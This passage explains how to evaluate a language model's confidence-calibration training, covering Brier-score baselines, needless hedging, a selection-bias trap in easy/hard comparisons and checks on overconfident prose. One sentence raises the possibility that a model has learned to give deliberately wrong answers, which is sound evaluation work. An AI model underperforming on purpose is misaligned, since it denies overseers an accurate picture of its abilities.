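The easiest failure to detect is a model giving every answer the same confidence. If a trained model's Brier score is no better than it would get by always stating its average accuracy, it hasn't learned to tell which of its answers are more likely to be right.

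To catch needless hedging, the developer can test the model on a few hundred questions that it answered correctly ten times out of ten before the training. Some hedges on these questions will be justified, since a model can guess right by luck. But if the share of hedged answers rises from 2% to 15%, the training has made the model less useful without making it more honest.

To compare accuracy on easy and hard questions before and after training, the developer should use one round of the old model's answers to sort the questions and a separate round to measure its accuracy. Suppose the old model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, and the developer uses the same round for both purposes, calling the questions it got right easy and the ones it got wrong hard. The old model would then score 100% on the easy questions and 0% on the hard ones, while an identical model asked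 again would score about 50% on both. The identical model would appear to have got worse on easy questions and better on hard ones, and this false gain could hide a real loss on hard questions. If accuracy on hard questions has fallen, the developer can find out why by asking them again and insisting on a guess. If the model guesses as well as before, it has only become more cautious, but if it guesses worse, it has either lost some of its ability or learned to give deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence.

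Scores computed from the model's stated percentages don't detect overconfident prose. To check the prose, the developer has to delete the percentages, show people the remaining text, and ask how likely each answer is to be right. If readers give the same estimate for answers the model marked 60% and answers it marked 95%, the training has changed the numbers but left the writing as overconfident as before.
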